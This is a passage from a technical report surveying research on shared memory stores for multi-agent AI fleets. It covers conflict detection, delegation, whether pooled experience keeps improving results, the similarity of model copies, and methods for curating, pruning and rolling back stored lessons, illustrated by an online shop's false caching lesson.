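The Tracer also guards against claims gaining credibility through repetition. It ignores how confident an agent says it is, and it raises an agent's trust level only when an outside check confirms the agent's claims. If agents keep switching an entry back and forth, the Tracer freezes it. But it monitors each entry separately, so agents could still copy the shop's false lesson about the cache into ten different entries without triggering a freeze.

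The researchers tested their own system and found its choices more accurate than those of last-write-wins on a synthetic benchmark (69% against 59%, counting only the cases each decided), but on two benchmarks built from real material the differences were small enough to be chance. The rules also didn't make the outcome fully predictable when agents wrote simultaneously. Processing the same writes one at a time always produced the same final state, but submitting them together reproduced that state in 30% of runs on one workload and never on the other two. No writes disappeared, but the active claim varied between runs.

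MemClaw, a commercial memory service, instead looks for contradictions after saving a new fact and marks the older fact as outdated. Margalit and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that sells it, measured the live service without comparing it to any other. In each of 200 trials, they tried to store two contradictory facts. In the 90 trials where the service accepted both, it always marked the older one as outdated, within about six seconds. But it resolved only 98 of the 200 trials overall, because a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 facts before the contradiction check ran. Some of the rejected facts were probably contradictions that looked like copies. The test facts were also unusually repetitive, so the filter would probably reject fewer in ordinary use.

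Other parts of MemClaw worked well, which shows that a working product can achieve fast updates and reliable provenance. In eight close measurements, a new fact took a median of 0.83 seconds to become visible to other agents. The service also correctly traced all 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before.

Neither system would catch the shop's conflict over retries. The Tracer compares claims only when agents write them to the same place in the store, and MemClaw compares only values for the same property of the same thing, such as the region where a service runs. The shop's advice about network errors and its advice about payments are stored in different places and don't describe the same property. Finding conflicts between separately written pieces of advice is still an unsolved engineering problem, unlike preventing lost updates.

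### Splitting the reading between agents

An agent that reads both instructions might notice the problem, but large fleets usually divide the reading as well as the writing. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* tested the effect of dividing the reading in November 2026, with 11 tasks in which agents review a company's documents and report warning signs. The researchers changed some of the numbers so that documents disagreed in 73 places, for example about a company's revenue. Three models did each task twice in each of three setups, with similar budgets. In the first, a single agent read everything. In the second, a lead agent could choose whether to delegate. In the third, the lead agent had to divide the documents among workers and rely on their reports.

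| | Agents read both figures | Both figures reached the lead agent | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Requiring agents to delegate made them more likely to find both figures but less likely to notice that the figures disagreed. Most of the loss happened when workers wrote their reports, which together included both figures for only 106 of the 301 pairs the workers had read between them. A worker who sees only one of the two revenue figures has no reason to think it matters, since nothing in that worker's documents contradicts it.

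Under required delegation, agents flagged conflicts much more often when one worker read both figures than when the figures went to different workers. The rates were 34.2% and 10.0%, compared with 22.5% and 18.9% for a single agent on the same cases. When both figures reached the lead, it flagged 72.2% of the conflicts if one worker had supplied both, but only 6 of 35 if they came from different workers. Conflicts that are harder to spot may also be more likely to be split between workers, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

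The fall from 16.2% to 13.2% is weak evidence that delegation generally makes agents worse at noticing conflicts, because it amounts to only 13 conflicts out of 438 opportunities and one of the three models did slightly better with required delegation. The evidence is stronger that agents don't notice more conflicts when they read more documents between them, because the extra pairs rarely reached an agent that could compare them. Optional delegation worked best for all three models, but two of them delegated in fewer than half of their runs, and the lead agent could always read the documents itself. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from a single agent seeing the evidence directly.

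A worker writing a report, like an agent writing an entry in a shared store, has to decide what to leave out without knowing what other agents have found. Partitioning the store makes it harder for agents to learn what others have found. If one of the shop's agents looks after the network notes and another the payment notes, they can't overwrite each other's work, but neither has much reason to read both instructions about retries. The shop could keep a single writer for each entry and have other agents regularly compare related entries from different writers. That would require extra reading, and somebody would have to guess which entries are related.

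## Whether experience pooled across agents keeps improving results

A fleet of agents may do better with a shared memory than without one, even though that memory can lose entries, mislead some agents and fail to show useful notes to others. If pooling experience keeps improving results, agents with the shared memory should outperform the same agents with no memory. They should also outperform agents that each keep a private memory, since otherwise the benefit comes from remembering rather than sharing. Their lead should keep growing as more agents contribute or more time passes.

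Even a store that passes all three tests compounds only if earlier lessons speed up later learning.

### A store that dozens of models share

In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable large test of pooled experience. They let 34 models, from small Llama models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, read from one store of past runs, most of which other models had produced. The tasks came from ALFWorld, which simulates a household, and WebArena, which has working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum.

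The store keeps only successful runs, cut into excerpts of five steps. It indexes each excerpt by the task, the previous five steps and what the agent could see at that point. An agent in a similar situation receives the closest match, which shows what another agent did next. At each step, a separate model call decides whether to search again.

Kim and colleagues also trained a ranking program to choose better excerpts. They had an agent attempt a training task without the store, then restarted it from a random point in that run with one excerpt added to its prompt. They scored the excerpt by how much the final result changed. The program learned from 3,550 such trials on ALFWorld and 290 on WebArena, using information such as the standard benchmark scores of the model that produced the excerpt.

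| | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | WebArena success | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Similarity search | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Best trained ranking | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

The gain on ALFWorld is large, but the gain on WebArena amounts to two of the 88 test tasks and disappeared with one of the three ranking methods.

To test whether a bigger store helps more, the researchers compared stores with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the excerpts. On ALFWorld, success rose with every increase. On WebArena, it dipped with the 50% store but reached 20.9% with the full one. Kim and colleagues suspect that the 50% store held enough distractors to mislead agents but too few good matches, much as irrelevant skills crowd out useful ones in a growing library. The dip could also be due to chance, since there were so few tasks.

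The rising curve on ALFWorld doesn't show much about whether adding contributors helps. Three models wrote 98.6% of that store, and the smaller versions of it kept the same mix, so the test mostly compares more and fewer records from the same three models. The other 31 models wrote only 1.4% of the excerpts but supplied 32% of those that agents retrieved. This suggests that variety is valuable, although retrieval counts don't show how much success would fall without those 31 models.

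Experience carried over to other types of task better on ALFWorld than on WebArena. When ALFWorld agents could read only about other types of task, they succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.6% when they could read everything. But all six ALFWorld task types involve finding an object and carrying it somewhere, so much of the advice fits any of them. On 47 WebArena tasks, the same restriction cut success from 29.8% to 19.1%.

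In another WebArena test, GPT-OSS 20B solved 16.6% of tasks without the store and 20.0% with it. It solved 40.4% when the store also contained successful runs of the same tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from records of the same tasks, which save repeated work but help little with new tasks.

These conditions were favorable for a memory. The benchmarks showed exactly which runs had succeeded, so no failed run could enter the store, and nothing in the simulated house or the websites changed afterwards. The test agents also added nothing to the store, so their mistakes couldn't spread. Kim and colleagues did not compare the pooled memory with private memories.

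### Shared memories that did worse than none

Less selective stores did much worse in *CoMem* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tested six existing memory designs on teams of agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The teams used four frameworks, which set how members divide the work and talk to each other. On planning puzzles that require long sequences of exactly worded steps, teams scored lower with memory than without it in 19 of the 24 combinations of design and framework. The table shows the three designs made for teams, along with CoMem, the researchers' own design.

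| Framework | No memory | MetaGPT | ChatDev | G-Memory | CoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 69.5 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| DyLAN | 67.8 | 52.8 | 68.7 | 59.5 | 69.5 |
| MacNet | 60.8 | 50.8 | 62.0 | 57.1 | 70.2 |
| CARD | 70.0 | 53.5 | 66.5 | 56.6 | 72.7 |

Yu and colleagues blame two processes. The first is noise, which builds up as agents record untested attempts and lucky successes until these outnumber the sound advice. The second is a loss of specialisation. Suppose that at the online shop one instance writes code and another reviews it. If the reviewer keeps reading the writer's notes on how to get changes through quickly, it may start approving changes instead of looking for faults, leaving the team without an effective reviewer.

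CoMem is designed to prevent both problems. Each agent first stores its lessons privately and drops any lesson that goes unused for several tasks in a row. A lesson moves to the shared pool only after the agent has used it in at least three tasks, with an average score at or above the team's usual level. Agents read from both their private store and the shared pool. Agents with CoMem outperformed agents without memory in all eight tests, by an average of 8.0 percentage points on ALFWorld and 4.7 on planning.

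The researchers measured scores but not noise or specialisation, and one of their results counts against the idea that shared memory hurts by making agents less specialised. With AutoGen, agents scored 69.5 on planning with no memory, 65.1 with only a shared pool, and 62.4 with only private memories. Private memories can't make agents more alike, because no other agent reads them. On these puzzles, the problem seems to be what the agents wrote down, whether or not they shared it.

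CoMem's advantage on planning is also fragile. In that test, it drops a private lesson after the lesson goes unused for five tasks. Changing the limit to three or eight tasks lowered the score to 66.2 and 67.3 respectively, both below the score with no memory. The researchers chose the best setting for each benchmark using results from that same benchmark, so a company that had to choose in advance should expect a smaller gain.

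### Sharing against remembering alone

Two other papers also tested private and shared memories separately. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna on 301 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and multi-step reasoning. Its system merges similar lessons from different agents and ranks a lesson partly by how well other agents did when they had it. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B on 100 coding tasks. Its combined design kept records of past tasks private and shared the procedures that agents drew from them. The four middle rows of the table come from the CoMem experiments.

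| Test | No memory | Private only | Shared only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 48.2 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 52.2 |
| ALFWorld, AutoGen | 79.1 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Planning, AutoGen | 69.5 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 74.4 |
| ALFWorld, DyLAN | 80.6 | 80.3 | 77.6 | 87.3 |
| Planning, DyLAN | 67.8 | 59.2 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Coding | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 46.9 |

Shared memory beat private memory in four of the six tests, but in three it was still worse than no memory. Having both was best in every test except coding, where private memory did best. Wu and colleagues think this is because team members had different roles, so a note from the agent that designs a program was of little use to the one that tests it. However, the gap was less than a point.

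In Li and colleagues' tests on GAIA, removing the shared store lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the private store lowered it by 1.3. They say that private experience contributed more, but these figures suggest the opposite. The shared store also held several agents' experience, so its advantage may come from having more material. That advantage is reason enough for a company to have its agents share experience, but it doesn't show that another agent's note is as useful to an agent as its own.

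Adding memory did not reliably improve results on GAIA. With the same model, all five rival memory systems that Li and colleagues tested scored 0.7 to 6.3 points lower than the agent did without memory.

### More agents

Ten agents can gather experience ten times as fast as one, and sharing it can help them learn faster. In an experiment at the storage maker Kioxia, described in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) had ten agents answer 50 questions each while sharing their successful runs and the rules they drew from them. The agents used ExpeL, the method behind the false rule about lamps, and reached a success rate of 62%. A single agent using the same method needed 500 questions to reach that rate. The results were averaged over eight repetitions.

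The ten agents thus learned as much from 500 attempts as one agent did, in a tenth of the time. Pooling sped up learning but did not change how much the agents learned per attempt. The agents appear to have worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so the single agent would have met each question ten times. Some of the improvement may come from remembering particular questions, which would not help with new ones.

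Li and colleagues varied the number of agents and tested them on 60 new GAIA questions. Each agent first gathered experience from 20 questions out of a pool of 105, so some agents drew some of the same questions. The third column is an estimate, not a figure from the paper, and assumes each agent drew its questions at random.

| Agents | Runs behind the store | Different questions covered | Accuracy |
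|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | about 36 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 80 | about 60 | 47.2% |
| 8 | 160 | about 86 | 55.0% |

The first two extra agents added 3.4 points each and the next four about 2 points each. Overlap in the questions the agents covered can account for the drop, since accuracy rose by roughly 0.3 points per newly covered question both times, with no sign of compounding or flattening. This growth couldn't have lasted, though, because 20 agents would already have covered about 103 of the 105 questions. Each rise also amounts to only a few test questions, and the mix of agent software changed along with the number of agents.

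Wu and colleagues instead increased the number of agents working together on each task. They gave teams of one, three, five and seven agents the same 16 research tasks in sequence, with memory throughout. The table shows the average score for the finished work.

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Tokens used by 7 agents compared with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 6.4 times |
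| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 61.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 75.7 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 5.0 times |

Only Qwen3-next-80B clearly benefited from a larger team. Larger teams had more of an advantage on the researchers' main measure, which also rewards good communication, but not at every size. For example, the five-agent Claude team overtook the seven-agent team after about the fifth task. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small team that makes good use of its experience can outperform a larger one. Sixteen tasks are few for a claim about long-term learning, and the study had no teams without memory for comparison, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to memory.

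### More time

Experience gathered over days or months should help more than an afternoon's worth, but it also has longer to decay. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a shared skill library for six simulated days, during which eight users had agents work on a benchmark of everyday office and computer tasks. Each night, a model read the day's records, grouped them by the skill involved, and proposed changes to the skills. The system ran the old and new versions side by side and adopted a change only if the new version did better.

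| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Search | 22.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The scores can't fall, because the table carries forward the best result so far. The later rises may be luck. Search scores rose on day 4 and safety scores on day 5, but according to the nightly logs, neither set of skills had changed the night before. The system had retested the existing skills and got higher scores. Every rise that followed a new or rewritten skill came on day 2.

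The first night's fixes were basic, such as checking that an input file exists before reading it. Many agents run into faults like that, so eight users found them within a day. Later proposals were more ambitious, including a complete procedure for turning documents into posters, but they did not beat the skills already in place. Over the six days, results improved a lot at the start and little after that, though Ma and colleagues expect more users and more varied tasks to produce further gains.

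Li and colleagues report a longer rise in agents that went through the same 165 GAIA questions three times, updating their memories after each answer. The share solved rose from 56.4% after the first pass to 67.9% after the second and 74.6% after the third, while agents without memory solved 52.1% in a single pass. But a question counted as solved if the agents got it right on any pass, so repeated attempts would raise the share even for agents that learned nothing. The rise also slowed, with the second pass solving 26% of the remaining questions and the third 21%.

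A third way to show progress is to add up, task by task, the difference in score between agents with and without memory. Wu and colleagues do this over 100 tasks and treat a rising total as evidence that memory keeps improving the results. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on research tasks, their system's total lead grew to 322 points. But a constant lead of 3.2 points per task would produce about the same total. The advantage is growing only if the total rises at an increasing rate.

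### Why another copy may add little

Most companies would fill a fleet with copies of one model rather than 34 different models. Copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this overlap in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The Ringelmann effect is an old finding that each person contributes less as their group grows.

If N agents answer the same question and the correlation between their answers is ρ, their answers contain as much information as this number of independent ones:

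N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, 30 agents count as 30. With perfect correlation they count as one. The correlation may itself change with the size of the team, so Bertalanič and Fortuna set ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The constant c sets how alike the agents are, and β sets how quickly that likeness fades as the team grows. If β is zero, the likeness never fades, and the team can't be worth more than 1/c independent agents, however many join. If β is between zero and one, the effective number of independent agents keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the team only when β is at least one.

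The researchers tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of Qwen2.5-7B. When the copies revised their answers after reading each other's, β was close to zero on all three sets of questions. The ceiling was 1.2 independent agents on the two multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on the maths problems. With c = 0.85, for instance, 30 copies are equivalent to 1.17 independent agents, and a thousand copies to 1.18.

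On the maths problems, copies that reread only their own work reached a higher effective number, about six, but the extra variety was mostly in their wrong answers. The researchers also found a ceiling when they compared which questions the copies got right. Larger models were more alike, and with Qwen2.5-32B the ceilings fell to between 1.0 and 1.3. Mixing three model families raised the ceilings for the small models to between 1.8 and 2.9.

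These agents all answered the same question, which limits what the law implies for a shared store. If thirty instances at the shop each inspect a different part of the software, they can bring back thirty different facts even if they think alike. Their similarity is a problem when they interpret the same evidence. If twenty copies conclude that switching off the cache made the release succeed, the store has twenty supporting entries but little more than one independent opinion. Similarity is also a problem when the fleet is stuck, because the thirtieth copy will probably try what the first one tried. Copies are therefore much better suited to collecting facts than to checking lessons or inventing new approaches.

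Training copies of a model to work together helps, though mainly by saving time. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to run an organisation in which a chief executive and up to eight specialists share the same weights and coordinate through a message board. The full organisation scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Across 12 benchmarks, however, a single agent allowed as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the organisation's average gain, but took about three times as long. The study tests teamwork within a task, not memory carried from one task to the next, but its result resembles Kioxia's in that many copies do faster what one agent can do with more time.

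### Learning the twelfth project faster than the first

Pooling can clearly save time and repeated work. Kim and colleagues also showed growth, at least with a store of verified successes in an unchanging environment. None of these experiments shows compounding, and most could not have detected it, because they measured how well agents performed and not how quickly they learned something new. They were also short. The longest series lasted a few hundred tasks or six simulated days, while in earlier tests it sometimes took a hundred or more updates before agents with rewritten stores did worse than agents with no memory.

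A better experiment would give several fleets the same twelve unfamiliar software projects, one after another, and count the runs each fleet needs to succeed on, say, 80% of a project's tasks. Each fleet would get the projects in a different order, so that a few easy projects at the end wouldn't be mistaken for faster learning. Some fleets would keep their shared store throughout, some would share notes within a project but start the next with an empty store, and the rest would keep only private memories. All would use the same model with fixed weights.

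Suppose the fleets that empty their stores need about 200 runs for every project. If the fleets that keep theirs need 150 for the second project and still 150 for the twelfth, experience helps them, but the benefit doesn't grow. If they need 150, then 120, then 100, and the number is still falling at the twelfth, their learning compounds. If it climbs back towards 200 or beyond, the old notes have begun to hinder them.

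The agents would have to judge their own work using the evidence a company would normally have, without a benchmark's answer key. Developers would also have to keep changing the earlier projects so that some notes go stale, and occasional tasks would have to send agents back to those projects. Running the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would show whether larger fleets only finish each project sooner or also need fewer total runs for the later ones. The experiment wouldn't have to take a year, because researchers can replay the recorded histories of real projects, as MemDev-Bench does.

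## What curation, versioning and pruning achieve

A company can deal with a bad entry before adding it to its store, while agents are using it, or after somebody has traced a failure to it. Acting early takes less work because no agent has copied the entry yet, but there is less evidence that the entry is bad.

### Testing an entry before the store accepts it

One way to test a lesson is to repeat the task it came from. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) builds a skill library this way. When an agent fails a task, a model that has the correct answer compares the failed attempt with a successful one and writes a short repair, which must not contain the answer. The agent then tries again with the repair in its prompt. If it succeeds, the repair is added to the library, but only for that task. For 88% of the failures, the model wrote a working repair within three attempts.

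SkillCommit generalises later and more cautiously. A similarity search finds up to four existing skills that resemble the new repair, and the agent tries each side on the other's tasks. For an existing skill p and a new repair q from task x, the compatibility score is

C(p, q) = (ρ(p, x) + Σ ρ(q, xⱼ)) / (1 + |W|)

Here ρ is 1 if the agent solves a task with only that entry to help it and 0 if it doesn't, and W is a sample of up to two tasks, xⱼ, that the existing skill already covers. In four of the six benchmarks, the score had to reach 2/3. A model also has to judge that both entries use the same method. The model then writes a broader skill that states when to use it and when not to. The agent retries all the original tasks with the broader skill, which then covers only the tasks the agent solves. If it solves too few, the library keeps the separate entries.

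In one benchmark, agents judge whether basketball teams' deals comply with the NBA's salary rules. An agent had approved two signings by the same team without noticing that the first used up an allowance the second needed. The repair was to update the team's position after each deal. Two other repairs, one of them about trades, relied on the same method, so the model combined all three. In another case, a proposed skill was meant to cover seven tasks, but its three drafts solved five, six and four of them. The library kept the second draft for the six tasks it solved and left the older skill in place.

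He and Yang compared SkillCommit with six other ways of learning from experience, on airline rules, NBA rules, two kinds of legal question and two kinds of puzzle. The table gives average scores.

| Model | No skills | Best of the six rivals | SkillCommit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.2 | 73.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.3 | 49.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with skills written by Qwen3.6-35B | 36.9 | 43.2 | 69.6 |

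Half of the 18 average scores from rival methods were below the score with no skills. On the airline questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 72 out of 100 right on its own. SkillCommit and ExpeL each corrected 24 of its 28 wrong answers, but ExpeL also caused errors on 8 questions the model had got right, while SkillCommit caused none. On the NBA questions, SkillCommit corrected 21 wrong answers and caused 2 new errors.

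All the checks contributed to the gains. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 13 of the 45 NBA questions right without skills and 32 with SkillCommit. It got 24 right when the library accepted repairs untested, 22 when it accepted broader skills without the final replay, and 19 when nothing checked which repairs belonged together. The last result fits the earlier evidence that models do damage when they merge unlike cases.

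SkillCommit used 7.7 million tokens to build its NBA library from 170 practice cases, compared with 5.0 million for ExpeL and 14.5 million for ACE. The number of replays rises faster than the number of cases. A skill that grows one case at a time until it covers n cases needs at least 2 + 3 + … + n replays, which is 5,049 for 100 cases. A more serious limitation is that SkillCommit needs repeatable tasks and an answer key to mark them. Replay also tests a skill only on tasks the agent has already seen, so a broad skill can still fail on a new one.

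*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the whole library. After each batch of tasks, a model proposes additions, edits and deletions. The agent then attempts a separate set of tasks with the changed library, which replaces the old one only if the score improves. On spreadsheet work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.3% without skills and 56.5% with this system. When the researchers removed the check and accepted every change, the score fell to 42.5%, slightly below the score with no skills.

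A check of this kind is only as reliable as its test set. With only 50 tasks, a change that does nothing can pass by luck nearly half the time. A larger test set reduces this problem, but every proposed change then takes more work to test.

### Pruning and repairing a store in use

Entries that pass a test can still go out of date, duplicate each other or stop working with the tools around them. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls such faults "technical debt", a programmers' term for shortcuts and neglected repairs that make later work harder. An agent may work around a faulty skill and finish its task, but the fault stays in the library for the next agent.

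SkillOps describes each skill by what it requires, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it can fail. It then applies simple rules to merge skills with identical text, retire duplicates that agents seldom use successfully, restore missing files or checks from a matching copy, and add a conversion step where one skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input. Cleaning a library of 2,000 skills cost less than a cent.

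The benefit of cleaning was also small. Song and colleagues gave seven kinds of agent the same 200-skill library before and after it was cleaned, and measured their success on household tasks.

| How the agent chooses skills | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by keywords and meaning | 38.2% | 41.1% | +2.9 |
| Search by keywords | 41.8% | 42.8% | +1.0 |
| Search by meaning | 32.3% | 33.4% | +1.1 |
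| Links between dependent skills | 42.8% | 43.6% | +0.8 |
| A model ranks the skills | 49.8% | 50.3% | +0.5 |
| Reads the whole library | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0 |
| Repairs skills while working | 41.3% | 43.8% | +2.5 |

Each figure comes from 555 attempts, so the largest gain is about 16 extra successes and a gain of half a percentage point is about three. Agents that searched for skills usually benefited more than agents that had a model rank the skills, probably because a model already avoids some of the bad ones. Song and colleagues conclude that cleaning may conflict with an agent's own repairs, but the self-repairing agent had the second-largest gain.

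They also tested libraries of up to 2,000 skills, mostly copies and deliberately damaged versions of real ones. Rules that look for identical text work well on exact copies, but they would miss most of the duplicates at the online shop, where thirty agents would describe the same discovery in thirty different ways.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of each kind of upkeep more clearly. Agents attempted the same problem up to 100 times. The problems were ten data-science competitions and 50 exercises in writing fast code for graphics chips. After each attempt, the agents received a score, and a model could add lessons to a library for that problem. The researchers changed one feature of the system at a time, using three models.

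| Change | Compared with | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a library and never tidy it | No library | 2.1% |
| Delete lessons that go unused for five attempts in a row | Untidied library | 4.1% |
| Turn proven lessons into permanent instructions | Untidied library | 3.0% |
| Merge similar lessons | Untidied library | 2.2% |

Deleting lessons improved results about twice as much as having the library did. With gpt-oss-120b, the oldest model tested, deletion left an average of 31 lessons at the end of a competition instead of 312. All three kinds of upkeep helped every model on both sets of problems, though this is less conclusive than it looks because all three were compared with the same runs without upkeep. One unlucky run among those would make all three look better.

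Merging lessons removed some of their conditions of use. One lesson was to keep calculations in FP32, a particular level of numerical precision, and it included a note that nobody had tried a certain faster method. The merged version was to meet "the required PRECISION contract", with the word PRECISION in place of the actual requirement, and the note about the untested method was gone. Another lesson recorded exactly where a line of code needed an extra closing bracket. After three merges, it had become general advice to balance brackets. The same error came back on attempt 79, and on attempt 80 the agent read the merged lesson, left the faulty line unchanged and failed again.

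Permanent instructions could instead become outdated. In one competition, an instruction about improving a type of model called LightGBM stayed in every prompt after the agent had switched to a neural network, and the neural network produced all 14 later records.

The five-attempt limit suits an agent working on one problem, but it is too short for a shared store. A lesson that applies to one task in twenty has a 77% chance of not applying to any of the next five. At 300 tasks a day around the clock, the shop's agents finish five tasks in 24 minutes. If a lesson applies to one task in a thousand, the shop would have to wait for about 4,600 tasks, or 15 days, to reduce the chance of deleting it before it is needed to 1%. Agents also overlook useful skills when a library is crowded, so an unused lesson may still be useful.

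The three upkeep methods improved gpt-oss-120b's results by 5.1% on average, and those of the newer GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol by about 2%. GPT-6 Sol had less to gain from a better-maintained library because it read about one lesson every two attempts, while gpt-oss-120b read six or seven per attempt.

Keeping a better record of past attempts helped more. The basic agent saw only its latest attempts, about six on average. When it saw a short digest of every attempt and could open the full record of any one, results improved by 8.6%. A single running summary of the same length improved them by only 0.3%, which is more evidence for keeping records separate.

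SELM prunes by results instead of use. Each skill has a utility score u, which the system updates after every batch from the average result r of the tasks where agents had the skill:

u ← 0.6u + 0.4r

A skill with a utility score of 0.8 that then fails completely drops to 0.48 after one batch and 0.17 after three, so even a long record of success protects it only briefly. Skills with low scores, or more votes against than for, go to what Hu and colleagues call a graveyard, and new skills can't use their names. Without the graveyard, the score on spreadsheet work fell from 56.5% to 50.4%, and without utility scores it fell to 46.3%.

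Blocking a name is a crude safeguard because the same bad advice can return under a different name. It can also keep out an entry that has become correct again, as can a rule against restoring replaced facts. The utility scores can wrongly attribute one skill's failure to another, a weakness they share with the selective deletion of past records.

In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 memory systems on 11 datasets. They found that cautious consolidation was the best default, and that updating only the affected part of a store was more efficient than reorganising all of it. CUPMem similarly checks only the entries that a new fact might affect. In the same comparison, stores that only add entries had trouble replacing specific facts. The most elaborate systems took far longer to build and search their indexes, often without a matching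 gain in accuracy. Two of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, one of the systems the paper describes.

### Cleaning the store on a schedule

A company can also let agents write freely and clean up the memory store afterwards. *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for its "dreaming" feature, explains that agents see only their own session when they write, so a store collects duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions.

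In a dream, a Claude model reads one existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It then writes a second store and leaves the original unchanged. In the new store, it merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found in the transcripts. This takes a few minutes to a few hours, and the company pays the ordinary price for the tokens the model uses. The company can inspect the new store and then connect agents to it or delete it. It can also give the model general instructions, such as to focus on coding style, but a request to change a particular sentence usually has no effect.

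In these descriptions, Anthropic explains how the feature works but gives no figures on whether agents do better with the new store. Evidence on similar methods is mixed. Merging equivalent lessons helped agents on AppWorld in one case, but hundreds of successive rewrites made other stores worse than having no store at all.

Keeping the original store limits the damage from a bad rewrite and lets the shop test the rewrite properly. The shop could give half its agents the old store and half the new one, on the same tasks, and compare the results. Someone who only reads the new store could easily approve a lesson that sounds sensible but has lost its most important condition.

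Frequent rewrites and lost entries would be two further problems for a busy fleet. If each of the shop's 300 daily tasks is a session, reading them all takes three dreams a day. If each dream starts from the previous one's output, the store is rewritten more than a thousand times a year. The new store begins as a copy of the old one, and the documentation describes no way to carry over what agents write to the old one while the dream runs. Unless the company pauses writing or copies those entries across, switching stores would lose them.

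### Undoing an entry and what came from it

Some bad entries will get past every check, so a store also needs a way to undo changes. A version history keeps each earlier text of an entry and records the date and writer of every change. Rollback restores one of those texts. If an agent replaces the correct July note about "make test-all" with the claim from an old setup guide, a maintainer can restore the July text in seconds.

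Rolling back a whole store is much less selective. Suppose the shop's agents write 20 useful notes a day and somebody discovers a bad note a month after it was written. Restoring the store to its state before that note would also remove about 600 good ones. Reversing only the bad entry is usually better, but that leaves everything agents have derived from it.

Ding and colleagues found that memory systems usually correct or delete only the entry itself. A summary written before the deletion still contains the deleted fact, and a skill or plan based on it may too. Only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed described any form of rollback, and those 27 cover three different operations: restoring the contents of the memory, reversing the finished steps of a task that stopped halfway, and compensating for effects outside the system, which is the rarest. For example, if a bad lesson made the shop charge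 a customer twice, the shop would have to refund the customer as well as restore the memory.

Software can find the descendants of a bad entry if each entry records its provenance, meaning the entries its writer relied on. If every entry leads to three others, a bad one would have 363 descendants after five generations (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). Some of these descendants will be correct because their writers also had other good evidence. The records may also link entries that the bad one didn't affect, since a system can easily record which entries were in an agent's prompt but not which ones influenced the agent. Maintainers would do less harm by marking the descendants as doubtful and checking the most-used ones first than by deleting them all.

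A read-only shared layer slows the spread of mistakes. All agents can read it, but they write to their own private stores, and only a maintainer or a separate checking process can copy an entry into the shared layer. CoMem's rule that an agent must first use a lesson successfully in several tasks is one way to decide what to copy. The drawback is that other agents may spend days rediscovering something that is still waiting for approval.

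Controls over access and versions don't by themselves provide a way to correct mistakes. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a shared memory that the Chinese technology company Tencent released as a beta in August 2026. New items are private until somebody shares them, a team can limit who reads each one, and Tencent tracks every item's owner, version and status. But Kerner found nothing in the launch documentation about correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already read and reused, or about what happens when two agents' memories conflict.

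### One bad lesson from start to finish

The shop's false lesson, "switch off the cache before a release", would get past many of these defences. It came from a release that failed only because of a brief network fault.

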